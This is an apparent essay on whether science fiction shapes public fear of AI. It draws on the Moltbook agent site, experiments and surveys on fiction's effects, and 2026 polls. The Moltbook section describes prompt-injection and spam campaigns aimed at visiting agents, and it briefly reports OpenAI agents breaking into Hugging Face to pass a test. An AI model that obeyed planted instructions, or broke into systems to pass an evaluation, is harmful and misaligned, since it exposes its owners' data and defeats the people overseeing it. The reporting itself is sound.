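Lewis, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, looked for posts that a person could not have written by hand. In a public archive of 290,251 posts with very precise timestamps, Lewis found that Dominus had left two comments 0.43 seconds apart on its first night, the second 601 characters long. The same agent wrote that a session on the site had left it feeling drained, and that it didn't know whether this was "genuine experience or sophisticated pattern-matching". Lewis acknowledges that the timing of Dominus's famous first post doesn't prove that a program wrote it.

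Li, however, treats similar bursts as a sign of human control. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of those Li first collected, nearly all on February 5 and often within a fraction of a second of each other. Li concluded that a person was running a bot farm. Both inferences can be right, because a program can write a comment while a human arranges for it to be posted. Someone who asks whether a Moltbook post was "really" by an AI may be asking about the writing or the posting.

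This also makes the most absolute dismissals of Moltbook too strong. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's judgment that the site was "more puppetry than autonomy", along with a remark by Cobus Greyling, whose company builds agents for businesses, that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Owners did set the agents up, but the heartbeat exists so that they don't have to direct each post.

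Who prompted Dominus hardly matters to the question of whether it is aware. A chatbot's description of its feelings is weak evidence that it has any, as LaMDA's was, and this would be true even on a site where no human had ever interfered. Lewis sets consciousness aside and says the agents describe themselves as they do because they keep rereading files about themselves.

It is easier to check whether agents are conspiring, because a conspiracy requires action. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander proposed judging posts by their causes and effects. If an agent complains that its human makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site, one can check whether it has that job. To plot, agents would at least have to talk to each other, and they rarely did. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), David Holtz of Columbia Business School found that more than 93% of comments got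 no reply and more than a third of messages were exact copies of viral templates. Li calculated that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks.

### How the trope worked on prompters, models and readers

Some people took the screenshots as proof that agents had become conscious or spontaneously turned against humanity, which the evidence didn't support. Fiction could have contributed at three points, and the case is strongest for the people who wrote the prompts. O'Reilly told Field that some were "playing on the fears of the whole robots-take-over, Terminator scenario". They didn't have to believe in that scenario, because anyone selling a messaging app for agents or hoping to be paid for clicks had a reason to choose the story that would spread furthest.

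The trope also came from the models themselves. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Huamani that models have learned a great deal of science fiction about AI, so an agent sent to Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment "with AI tropes associated with it". Lewis had seen this happen in 2024 on Butterflies, an app for making artificial characters, after designing a character to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. Within hours it was presenting itself as an evil superintelligence intent on destroying cities with drones, though it couldn't write even the simplest program correctly. Some things on Moltbook didn't come from films. The lobsters came from OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and the phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions.

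It is harder to know how fiction affected readers. Li writes that audiences were "primed to find evidence of AI sentience", but Li studied posts and did not survey their readers. Many readers went wrong earlier, by believing Moltbook's claim that only agents could post. People can believe that claim without any influence from science fiction. Specialists made the same mistake after Wiz had published its findings. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that "there are no human users in the interaction loop", and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (June 2026) describes a platform "populated entirely by autonomous AI agents".

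Moltbook also differs from the Facebook scare of 2017, when reporters made a dull transcript sound menacing. The Moltbook posts were menacing in themselves, and even a reader who had never heard of Skynet would have found agents announcing the end of humanity. Fiction probably did more to shape what people and models wrote than to distort how readers understood it. The posts about consciousness could also persuade readers, through the ELIZA effect, that the agents had minds.

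### The open database

While people argued about the manifestos, the site's database was open to outsiders. 404 Media reported that anyone could use it to take control of any agent and post as it. Wiz found 35,000 email addresses there, along with private messages in which agents had shared passwords to paid AI services. Its researchers also altered a live post to prove that they could. An attacker could have planted instructions for thousands of visiting agents to read and perhaps obey, which is known as prompt injection. O'Reilly warned that the attacker might then gain access to whatever else an agent handled for its owner, including flight check-ins and encrypted chats.

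Wiz and Moltbook's team fixed the security holes in a little over three hours, but people kept using the site for attacks. *When Agents Talk* found that human operators had bypassed the checks on new accounts to run large spam and prompt-injection campaigns. None of this required an agent with feelings or ill will. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, told Fortune that Moltbook was "a wake-up call in many ways".

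Mollick thought the site was mostly role-play by people and agents, but he saw a future risk of independent agents coordinating in strange ways and spiraling out of control. OpenAI's agents did coordinate in July, when they attacked Hugging Face, though their aim was to pass a test.

Moltbook continued after the craze ended. In February it began giving posters a lobster-themed math puzzle in garbled text. Language models can solve the puzzle faster than people, though a person can give it to a chatbot. Meta, Facebook's parent company, bought the site in March for an undisclosed sum. By May 6, according to *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, an archive of the site held 3.1 million posts, and 179,062 agents had been active there. In June Moltbook claimed nearly 2.9 million registered agents and listed about 207,000 of them as verified by a human owner.

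## What studies find about fiction's effect on attitudes to AI

Nobody surveyed the people who read Moltbook's manifestos or the headlines about Facebook's bots, so we can only infer how much films influenced them. Researchers can measure that influence more directly by showing a story or a picture to some people and not others, comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, or interviewing people about the futures they imagine.

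### Killer robots under two names

Campaigners for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets call them "killer robots". In 2013 a critic writing in Forbes accused them of scare tactics, and Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the name frightens people. In the survey, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about such weapons, using dry military terms with half of them and "lethal robots" or "killer robots" with the other half. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, but the wording made almost no difference. One reader of the blog worried instead that a comic-book name would make a serious issue look silly. Carpenter had wanted to test for that too, and found no sign of it.

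Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether having films in mind affected people's opinions of autonomous weapons. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarized it on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and television series they had seen, including several about killer robots. As a simple form of priming, half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterward. Young and Carpenter also varied the name again.

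Neither the name nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and the gap was wider among those who had just answered the questions about films, but only for the keenest viewers.

The reminder probably caused the extra opposition among these viewers, because the study randomly chose who answered the film questions first. But it didn't randomly assign people to be keen viewers, so their greater opposition in general could have causes other than their viewing. An effect that appears only in a small part of a sample is also more likely to be a fluke.

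Opposing a weapon isn't a factual belief, so opposition alone doesn't show that someone is too credulous. People's reasons are more informative. When Young and Carpenter asked respondents to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. People don't always know where their opinions come from, but the objection that a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill is no weaker if someone first got it from a film.

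### Pictures of Skynet

A picture might remind people of films more strongly than a question does. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 Americans a short definition of AI with different pictures. Some saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the murderous AI from an Avengers film. Others saw images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two real household robots, or no picture.

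The researchers also varied the text. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and some read that it "could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both statements or neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

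The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, and the text made a slight one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the gloomy one, but neither group differed significantly from those who read nothing extra, who averaged 2.50. The pictures seemed to matter only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron beside the gloomy sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants beside the hopeful one.

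That gap of about half a point is less impressive than it looks, because it separates the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the extremes of so many groups. The two groups also read different sentences, so the pictures can't account for the whole gap. Still, it makes sense that the matching pairs scored highest and lowest. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from the pictures until they read the text.

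If so, a picture of the Terminator should have little effect above an article on software testing and might have slightly more above one on human extinction. But the picture and the sentence were both very brief, and the Skynet logo may have meant nothing to many people. The researchers ran the experiment in March 2020, when few people had used an AI system more capable than a voice assistant.

### What a whole film does

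Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an aging jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

Students who had watched the robot film rated their idea of what a robot could do for elderly people a full point clearer on a five-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot. That difference was 0.16 points, give or take about half a point, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

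Appel and colleagues nevertheless argued that the film indirectly encouraged acceptance. It gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. Only the first step was tested by random assignment. The others are correlations between students' answers, and someone who already liked robots might have given higher scores on all of them. If the film did have this indirect effect, something else must have worked against it, and the researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can also put people off.

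They also acknowledged that a film about a dangerous machine might have had a different effect. *Robot & Frank* portrays its robot sympathetically, so the study can't show how *The Terminator* affects an audience. The study does show that a film can give people a lasting picture of a technology without much changing how they feel about it. In an earlier experiment, two members of the team found that people who read a short story about a robot thought the robot was less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did.

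Other experiments that Appel and colleagues cite found that people use information from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from more realistic stories. This gives some support to defenders of science fiction, because audiences seem to be somewhat wary of what a story tells them when the setting is strange.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, the genre of *The Hunger Games*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce trust in politics. The experiments were not about AI, but they give reason not to assume that audiences take away a story's moral.

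### Frequent viewers and everyone else

Researchers can't test cultivation, the slow influence that many critics have in mind, by showing people a single picture or film, so they usually compare people with different viewing habits. In 2017 Liang and Lee reported on a nationally representative American survey in which about a quarter of respondents had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. People exposed to more science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of that figure, less than half of one percent, is the share of the variation in fear that goes along with exposure to science fiction. Researchers could detect such a weak relationship only because they surveyed about 1,500 people.

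*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2025) nonetheless cites Liang and Lee's survey as evidence that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety" about AI. This review makes the strongest case against science fiction in the literature, but most of the works it covers did not measure whether fiction makes people more afraid. They include a philosophical work on robots and ethics, a report on teaching AI ethics with science fiction, a catalog of hopes and fears in more than 300 works, and a comparison of Chinese and American news coverage of AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The review also attributes Liang and Lee's finding that about a quarter of respondents were fearful to a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics, so it counts one survey twice.

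Another study in the review did measure beliefs. People who got information about AI from entertainment were about 1.4 times as likely as others to believe that AI could take their jobs, and about 1.4 times as likely to believe that it could conduct surveillance. Whatever led people to these beliefs, they aren't good examples of people being too credulous, because companies and governments do use AI for surveillance and to replace some workers.

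Another survey points in the opposite direction. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction thought more should be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society than to harm it. This survey also contained the experiment with pictures. Paul Brewer, a communication professor who worked on both, found the result fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively.

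We can't tell from either correlation what effect the films had. Watching science fiction may change people's attitudes, but their attitudes may also affect what they watch, since someone fascinated by AI will seek out films about it and someone frightened of it may avoid them. A third trait, such as a love of new technology, could also lead people both to watch science fiction and to like AI. Suppose, for illustration, that films have no effect, and that 80% of people who love new technology want more AI development, compared with 40% of everyone else. If technology lovers make up 65% of frequent viewers and 40% of nonviewers, then 66% of frequent viewers and 56% of nonviewers will want more development, which is almost exactly what the Delaware team found.

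Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed the same survey, adjusting for how closely people followed technology news and for their education, income, sex, politics, religious attendance and trust in science. After these adjustments, frequent viewers of science fiction were not significantly more or less favorable to AI than other people.

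The team also questioned 1,205 of the respondents again about six months later, which gives better evidence about cause because it shows whose views changed. Science fiction viewing didn't predict any change, but people who followed technology news almost every day became more favorable to AI, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, relative to people who rarely followed it. In the news stories the team sampled from that period, AI appeared as a tool of progress more often than as a danger.

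An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects in different groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were considerably more favorable to AI than nonviewers. But fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or coworkers were much less favorable than fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news made hostile machines seem implausible, while conversations focused on them because they are more dramatic than helpful ones. These are reasonable guesses, but the two patterns together accounted for less than one percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

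The survey also asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 of the 1,936 respondents, or less than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet. About 13% mentioned a danger, such as job losses, surveillance or a machine takeover, but frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to do so. Only 1% mentioned both a danger and a fictional AI. These answers give little support to the idea that the Terminator is the example of AI that comes to mind most easily, though many were only a word or two long and may leave out films that people would have thought of a moment later.

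Watching science fiction can go with both enthusiasm and worry about AI. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. Those who watched more science fiction were more likely to support art made with AI, and also more likely to believe that such programs would take jobs. This may help explain why the keenest viewers in Young and Carpenter's experiment disliked autonomous weapons while frequent viewers in Delaware's survey favored AI. A person can want more medical software without wanting armed robots, and the films portray the two differently.

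### Whether a fictional future seems likelier

Fiction might also make an event seem more likely without making anyone afraid. In February 2024, communication researchers asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Nobody can do this, but several episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* are based on it. The researchers also asked how often people watched science fiction and how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching.

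People who watched more science fiction were not significantly more likely to expect mind uploading, but people who felt more immersed in it were slightly more likely to. On a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely), the most immersed viewers scored about a quarter of a point higher than people who felt no immersion or didn't watch, after adjustment for other traits. Following science and technology news was about three times as strongly associated with expecting mind uploading.

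This is roughly what the theory of narrative transportation predicts, since absorbed viewers should argue less with what a story implies. But the researchers questioned people only once, and people who already think mind uploading is plausible may be more easily absorbed in a story about it. It is also unclear whether the absorbed viewers were too credulous, because nobody knows how to upload a mind and there is little evidence about whether anyone ever will.

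The result is somewhat relevant to whether fiction makes people see minds in AI, because people who expect a computer to hold a human mind presumably think computers can have minds. The other experiments and surveys described here were about danger, usefulness or support. The best evidence that fiction affects whether people see minds in AI is still the finding that science fiction fans give AIs more moral consideration, but that finding also doesn't show that fiction is the cause.

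### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys rarely separate what people can imagine from what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) did so in *Envisioning AI futures*, which reports interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to describe a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected to happen.

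The students easily imagined negative futures, such as wars against robots, machine dictatorships and a world in which nobody needed people any more. Many of these came from films. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand they expected the interviewer to understand, as when one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without a prompt, although only 15 said they liked it. Some knew the stories only from jokes, the internet and other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

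More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about than the positive one, and one explained that it had more potential for drama. In their positive futures, students hoped for better health care and education, or for robots that would wash the dishes, but most gave few details. They often described just a more convenient version of the present, and made only a few references to films (*Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*). Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the positive and negative accounts an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

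The students were much more cautious about what they expected to happen. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought the films exaggerated real problems, such as people's dependence on machines, and that milder versions could occur. They generally thought the worst outcomes were unlikely and placed them 100 to 200 years away. A few found the portrayals so negative that they became more optimistic about AI.

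The students were therefore not too quick to believe in a robot uprising, even though they could describe one in detail. Some may have underestimated the danger instead. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction within ten years is even roughly right, assuming that the danger is at least a century away would be a serious error. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like the plot of a film. Critics of science fiction seldom mention this risk, and some encourage it with jokes about the Terminator.

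The interviews are weaker evidence that fiction created the imagination gap. Vicsek and Pinter did not ask about subjects other than AI, and people may find it easier to describe a ruined city than an ideal one even without a famous film to draw on. A disaster is easy to tell as a story, but it is hard to describe a good future without saying whose wishes it satisfies. Asking for a "very negative future" also invites people to think of the most dramatic story they know. Students' own reports of influence are uncertain evidence too. Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it during the interview. They may have been unaware of its influence, or they may have used a familiar name for something they would have thought of anyway.

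Students interviewed in 2024 relied less on films than those interviewed in 2021 and 2022, which supports the idea that people rely on films when they lack better information. Most of the earlier students had never used an advanced AI system, and some mentioned Siri only to say that it didn't count. By 2024 many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and students talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency showed how exaggerated the old stories were, but others thought it made them more believable. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed students in one city, and different students each time, so their interviews don't show how any individual's views changed.

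### Vivid disasters and duller harms

The blogger djhdcj argued that Skynet distracts people from duller problems such as biased hiring software. Vicsek and Pinter share the concern because their students described distant uprisings more vividly than existing problems, especially before ChatGPT. But in experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, people who had read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as aware of its present harms, according to the University of Zurich. Hoes concluded that debate about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones.

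The experiments used warnings presented as news, not fiction, and they can't show how lawmakers spend their time. Still, if direct warnings of catastrophe don't make people forget about present harms, a passing reference to the Terminator probably doesn't either.

The studies give little support to the idea that science fiction has made the general public more afraid of AI. The clearest signs of fear were a correlation of 0.06 and a reaction among the keenest viewers, whom other surveys found at least as friendly to AI as everyone else. There is also little evidence that fiction makes a future seem likelier, and people's expectations were more strongly related to following the news than to fiction. The best-supported effect is on what people can imagine. A film gave students a lasting idea of what a robot could do, and most of the students in Budapest borrowed from science fiction when they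 talked about the future. Critics may mistake these borrowed images for beliefs.

A better experiment could settle some of this, perhaps by borrowing the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Its participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of articles, which for some of them covered severe, large-scale risks. Researchers could replace the articles with *The Terminator* for one group, *Her* for another and an equally gripping film without machines for a third. They could then ask how likely an AI takeover is and whether a chatbot has feelings, and repeat the questions some months later. The most useful comparisons would be between the *Terminator* group and the third group on takeover, and between the *Her* group and the third group on chatbot feelings. The experiment would still measure the effect of one more film on people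 who have heard about killer robots all their lives.

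## Public concern in 2026 and how much fiction can explain

In the autumn of 2026 several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity, and most people took the possibility seriously. Critics blame science fiction for this kind of alarm. Researchers who compared individual viewers found at most a weak link between watching science fiction and fearing AI, but such comparisons can't show how decades of the same stories have affected a whole country. Polls are a better place to look for that effect, but interpreting them requires knowing what respondents were agreeing to.

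### What the pollsters asked

Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, though the figures add up to 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from the same poll, but calling a risk moderate does not amount to being terrified.

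Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30 with the largest figure, 73% of adults concerned about a threat to human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The smallest figures are from before the Hugging Face break-in. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

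| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29 to June 3 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| The Argument, same poll | The voter's two most important issues | 6% included AI |
| Politico, September 13 to 15 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
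| AP-NORC, September 24 to 28 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen. A patient with a 2% chance of dying in an operation may be very concerned and still expect to go home. Quinnipiac asked about a threat that future systems could pose, so people who thought extinction very unlikely could truthfully say that it concerned them somewhat. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, and only about a quarter said yes. The Argument also polled voters instead of all adults, and polled them before the summer's news, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

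Politico's 63% includes people who chose "moderate", which can mean anything from a one-in-fifty chance to an even one and is the natural choice for someone who has never thought about the matter. Without them, the figure is 37%. The AP-NORC question did not mention extinction, and a person could think AI is developing too fast because of its effect on jobs or schools.

The question about priorities produced the lowest figure. In The Argument's poll, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought it likely but left AI out of their top two. Someone who really expected AI to kill everyone would presumably rank it above grocery prices. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Some people may also feel there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota,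 told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The claim in Jain's headline that these voters don't care goes too far, because a voter limited to two issues may care a good deal about a third.

It is hard to call people overcredulous when it is unclear how strongly they hold this belief. The respondents most likely to believe more than the evidence supports are the 27% who called extinction likely and the 17% who called it almost certain. Most of the others said that a serious risk exists or that they would like developers to slow down.

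### How much heavy viewing could add

Suppose that 30% of adults watch a lot of science fiction, and that 70% of them are worried about AI, compared with 60% of everyone else. Overall, 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 60 = 63% of adults would be worried, the same as in the Politico poll. If heavy viewers were no more worried than other people, the total would be 60%, so their viewing adds 3 points.

These numbers are invented, and 10 points is a high estimate for so weak a link. For heavy viewing to account for 20 of the 63 points, the share of people who are worried would have to be 67 points higher among heavy viewers than among everyone else. With everyone else at 43%, the share among heavy viewers would be 110%, which is impossible.

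But this calculation compares heavy viewers with other people, so it leaves out any effect that fiction has on both. For example, 40% of Americans might worry about AI if nobody had ever told a story about killer machines, and the stories might raise this to 60% among people who watch little science fiction and 70% among people who watch a lot. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a difference of 10 points and conclude that viewing adds 3 points to the national figure, when the true effect of the stories is 23 points.

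Stories about AI plausibly reach nearly everyone. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of a list of films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. People who have seen none of them still hear the jokes and read headlines about Skynet. The student in Budapest, for example, felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having watched it.

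The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same problem in 1985. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would find no difference in smoking and would conclude that the disease was genetic. They would see the effect of cigarettes only by comparing that population with one that smoked less. For science fiction, the nearest equivalents are comparisons of one country across years or of several countries in the same year.

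### Old films and recent worry

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results since 2021. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
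|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30 to 49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern barely changed between 2021 and December 2022, rose 14 points by the next survey in the summer of 2023, and then leveled off. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so its release doesn't explain the timing of the rise. AI itself had changed, and so had what people heard about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of voters in a YouGov poll that July agreed with the statement.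 People can agree with a poll statement without much conviction, though only about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024 agreed.

A few new films about dangerous AI also came out in 2023, including *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue program as the villain. They may have raised concern a little. But to explain the increase, they would have needed to have an effect within months that *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had not had by 2022. The increase was also about as large among people over 65 as among people under 30.

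The age groups also fit poorly with cultivation theory. Americans aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were roughly 8 to 22 when *The Terminator* came out. They were the least concerned age group in 2026, and their concern had fallen by 12 points since 2023, while concern among adults under 30 had risen by 13. This is only a rough test, because films stay in circulation and the people in each age group change every year. Still, if growing up with films like *The Terminator* had a large, lasting effect, it would be surprising for that generation's concern to fall.

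Recent events don't explain everything either. By the end of September 2026, Americans had read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and about Anthropic employees who feared extinction. Yet Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

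Public opinion changed much more about data centers than about AI's effect on the country. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same people in late winter and early summer. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, too small a difference to be meaningful. Fiction probably doesn't explain the growing opposition to data centers, since no famous film is about their electricity bills. The second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, so the survey can't measure the effect of that news.

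A general question about daily life may be a poor way to detect a change in the fear of extinction. The autumn polls do show that people had sources other than films. In the Reuters poll, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development. In Politico's, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone who trusts a sincere insider may be wrong, but that is a different mistake from believing a film.

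None of this rules out a joint effect, in which the films had no influence until ChatGPT reminded people of them. Americans who had never heard of HAL might have been less alarmed by ChatGPT. Checking this would require studying people who grew up with other stories.

### Countries with other stories

People often contrast Hollywood's killer machines with the friendly robots of East Asia, such as Japan's Astro Boy, who protects humans. In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, including South Korea but not Japan. They asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard "artificial intelligence", and coders sorted the written answers into overlapping groups. They also asked whether AI would be good or bad for society in the long run. The last column covers only people who had heard of AI.

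| Country | Answer expressed worry | Answer mentioned the future, robots or science fiction | Expected AI to be mostly bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| United States | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 34% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 38% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 24% | 8% |

The first column may offer some support to critics of Hollywood. Worry was highest in three English-speaking countries and France, and South Koreans were less than half as likely as Americans to express it. Kelley and colleagues noted that this fits earlier claims that the English-speaking press and popular media stress the threats from AI, but they also cited a study that found New York Times coverage of AI more optimistic than pessimistic.

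The stories differ less from country to country than this argument requires. Hollywood sells its films everywhere, and India has its own famous killer robot in *Enthiran* (2010), a hugely popular Tamil film in which a scientist's android falls in love with the scientist's fiancée and goes on a rampage. A Brazilian in the survey feared that an AI might "become too autonomous and turn against us". Nobody asked respondents which films they had seen, so the survey can't link their worry to any particular story.

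Much else differs between these countries. India, Nigeria and Brazil are poorer than the others, and people there may have had more to gain from a new technology. Their online panels also leaned toward city dwellers. In India, the average respondent was 30 years old, 70% were men, and survey companies know that panel members there tend to tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. South Korea is rich, so poverty can't explain its low level of worry. But it had more robots per worker than any other country, and its people often mentioned home automation and voice assistants, so familiarity might have reassured them. Still, 61% of South Koreans expected AI to weaken personal relationships, more than in any other country.

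The middle column is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that fiction makes people afraid of AI. South Korea and Brazil mentioned robots and films most, but worried less than the United States. Coders put answers such as "advanced technology" in the same group as answers that named Skynet, so the figures don't isolate science fiction. Still, they give no sign that people worry more in countries where more people think of AI as something from the future.

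The survey is also old. In 2019, 40% of respondents said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, and only 13% from using products that contained it. In Annenberg's poll of the summer of 2026, 79% of Americans had used AI in the past month. If films shape people's views of AI when they have no experience with it, people who never use AI should be the most pessimistic, and they were. Among nonusers, 54% expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But people may avoid AI because they already distrust it. Concern also rose in Pew's surveys as chatbots spread, when it should have fallen if using AI corrected what people had learned from films.

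### What people say they are afraid of

Pollsters who let people choose their own subject mostly hear about things other than machines turning on people, which should be the main fear if the public had learned about AI from *The Terminator*. In the spring of 2026, the polling company Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults speak their answers into a microphone. Its report, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), lists the most common worries as a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and faked videos.

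Polls that list possible harms give similar results. WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) describes an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to the hacking of secure systems and 65% feared major job losses. In Annenberg's polls, most people expected AI to harm privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%), but 57% expected it to help medical research, so they don't seem to regard AI as simply evil. Annenberg's list of 13 areas did not include the loss of human control.

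Jobs may be the main reason young adults have grown so much more worried about AI. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while their general concern rose from 39% to 55%. Older adults' expectations about jobs changed less.

Polls that ask about AI rebellion do find fear of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as said the same of protecting workers. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% named humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents. Human misuse is therefore the more common fear, but a substantial minority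 worry more about AI acting on its own.

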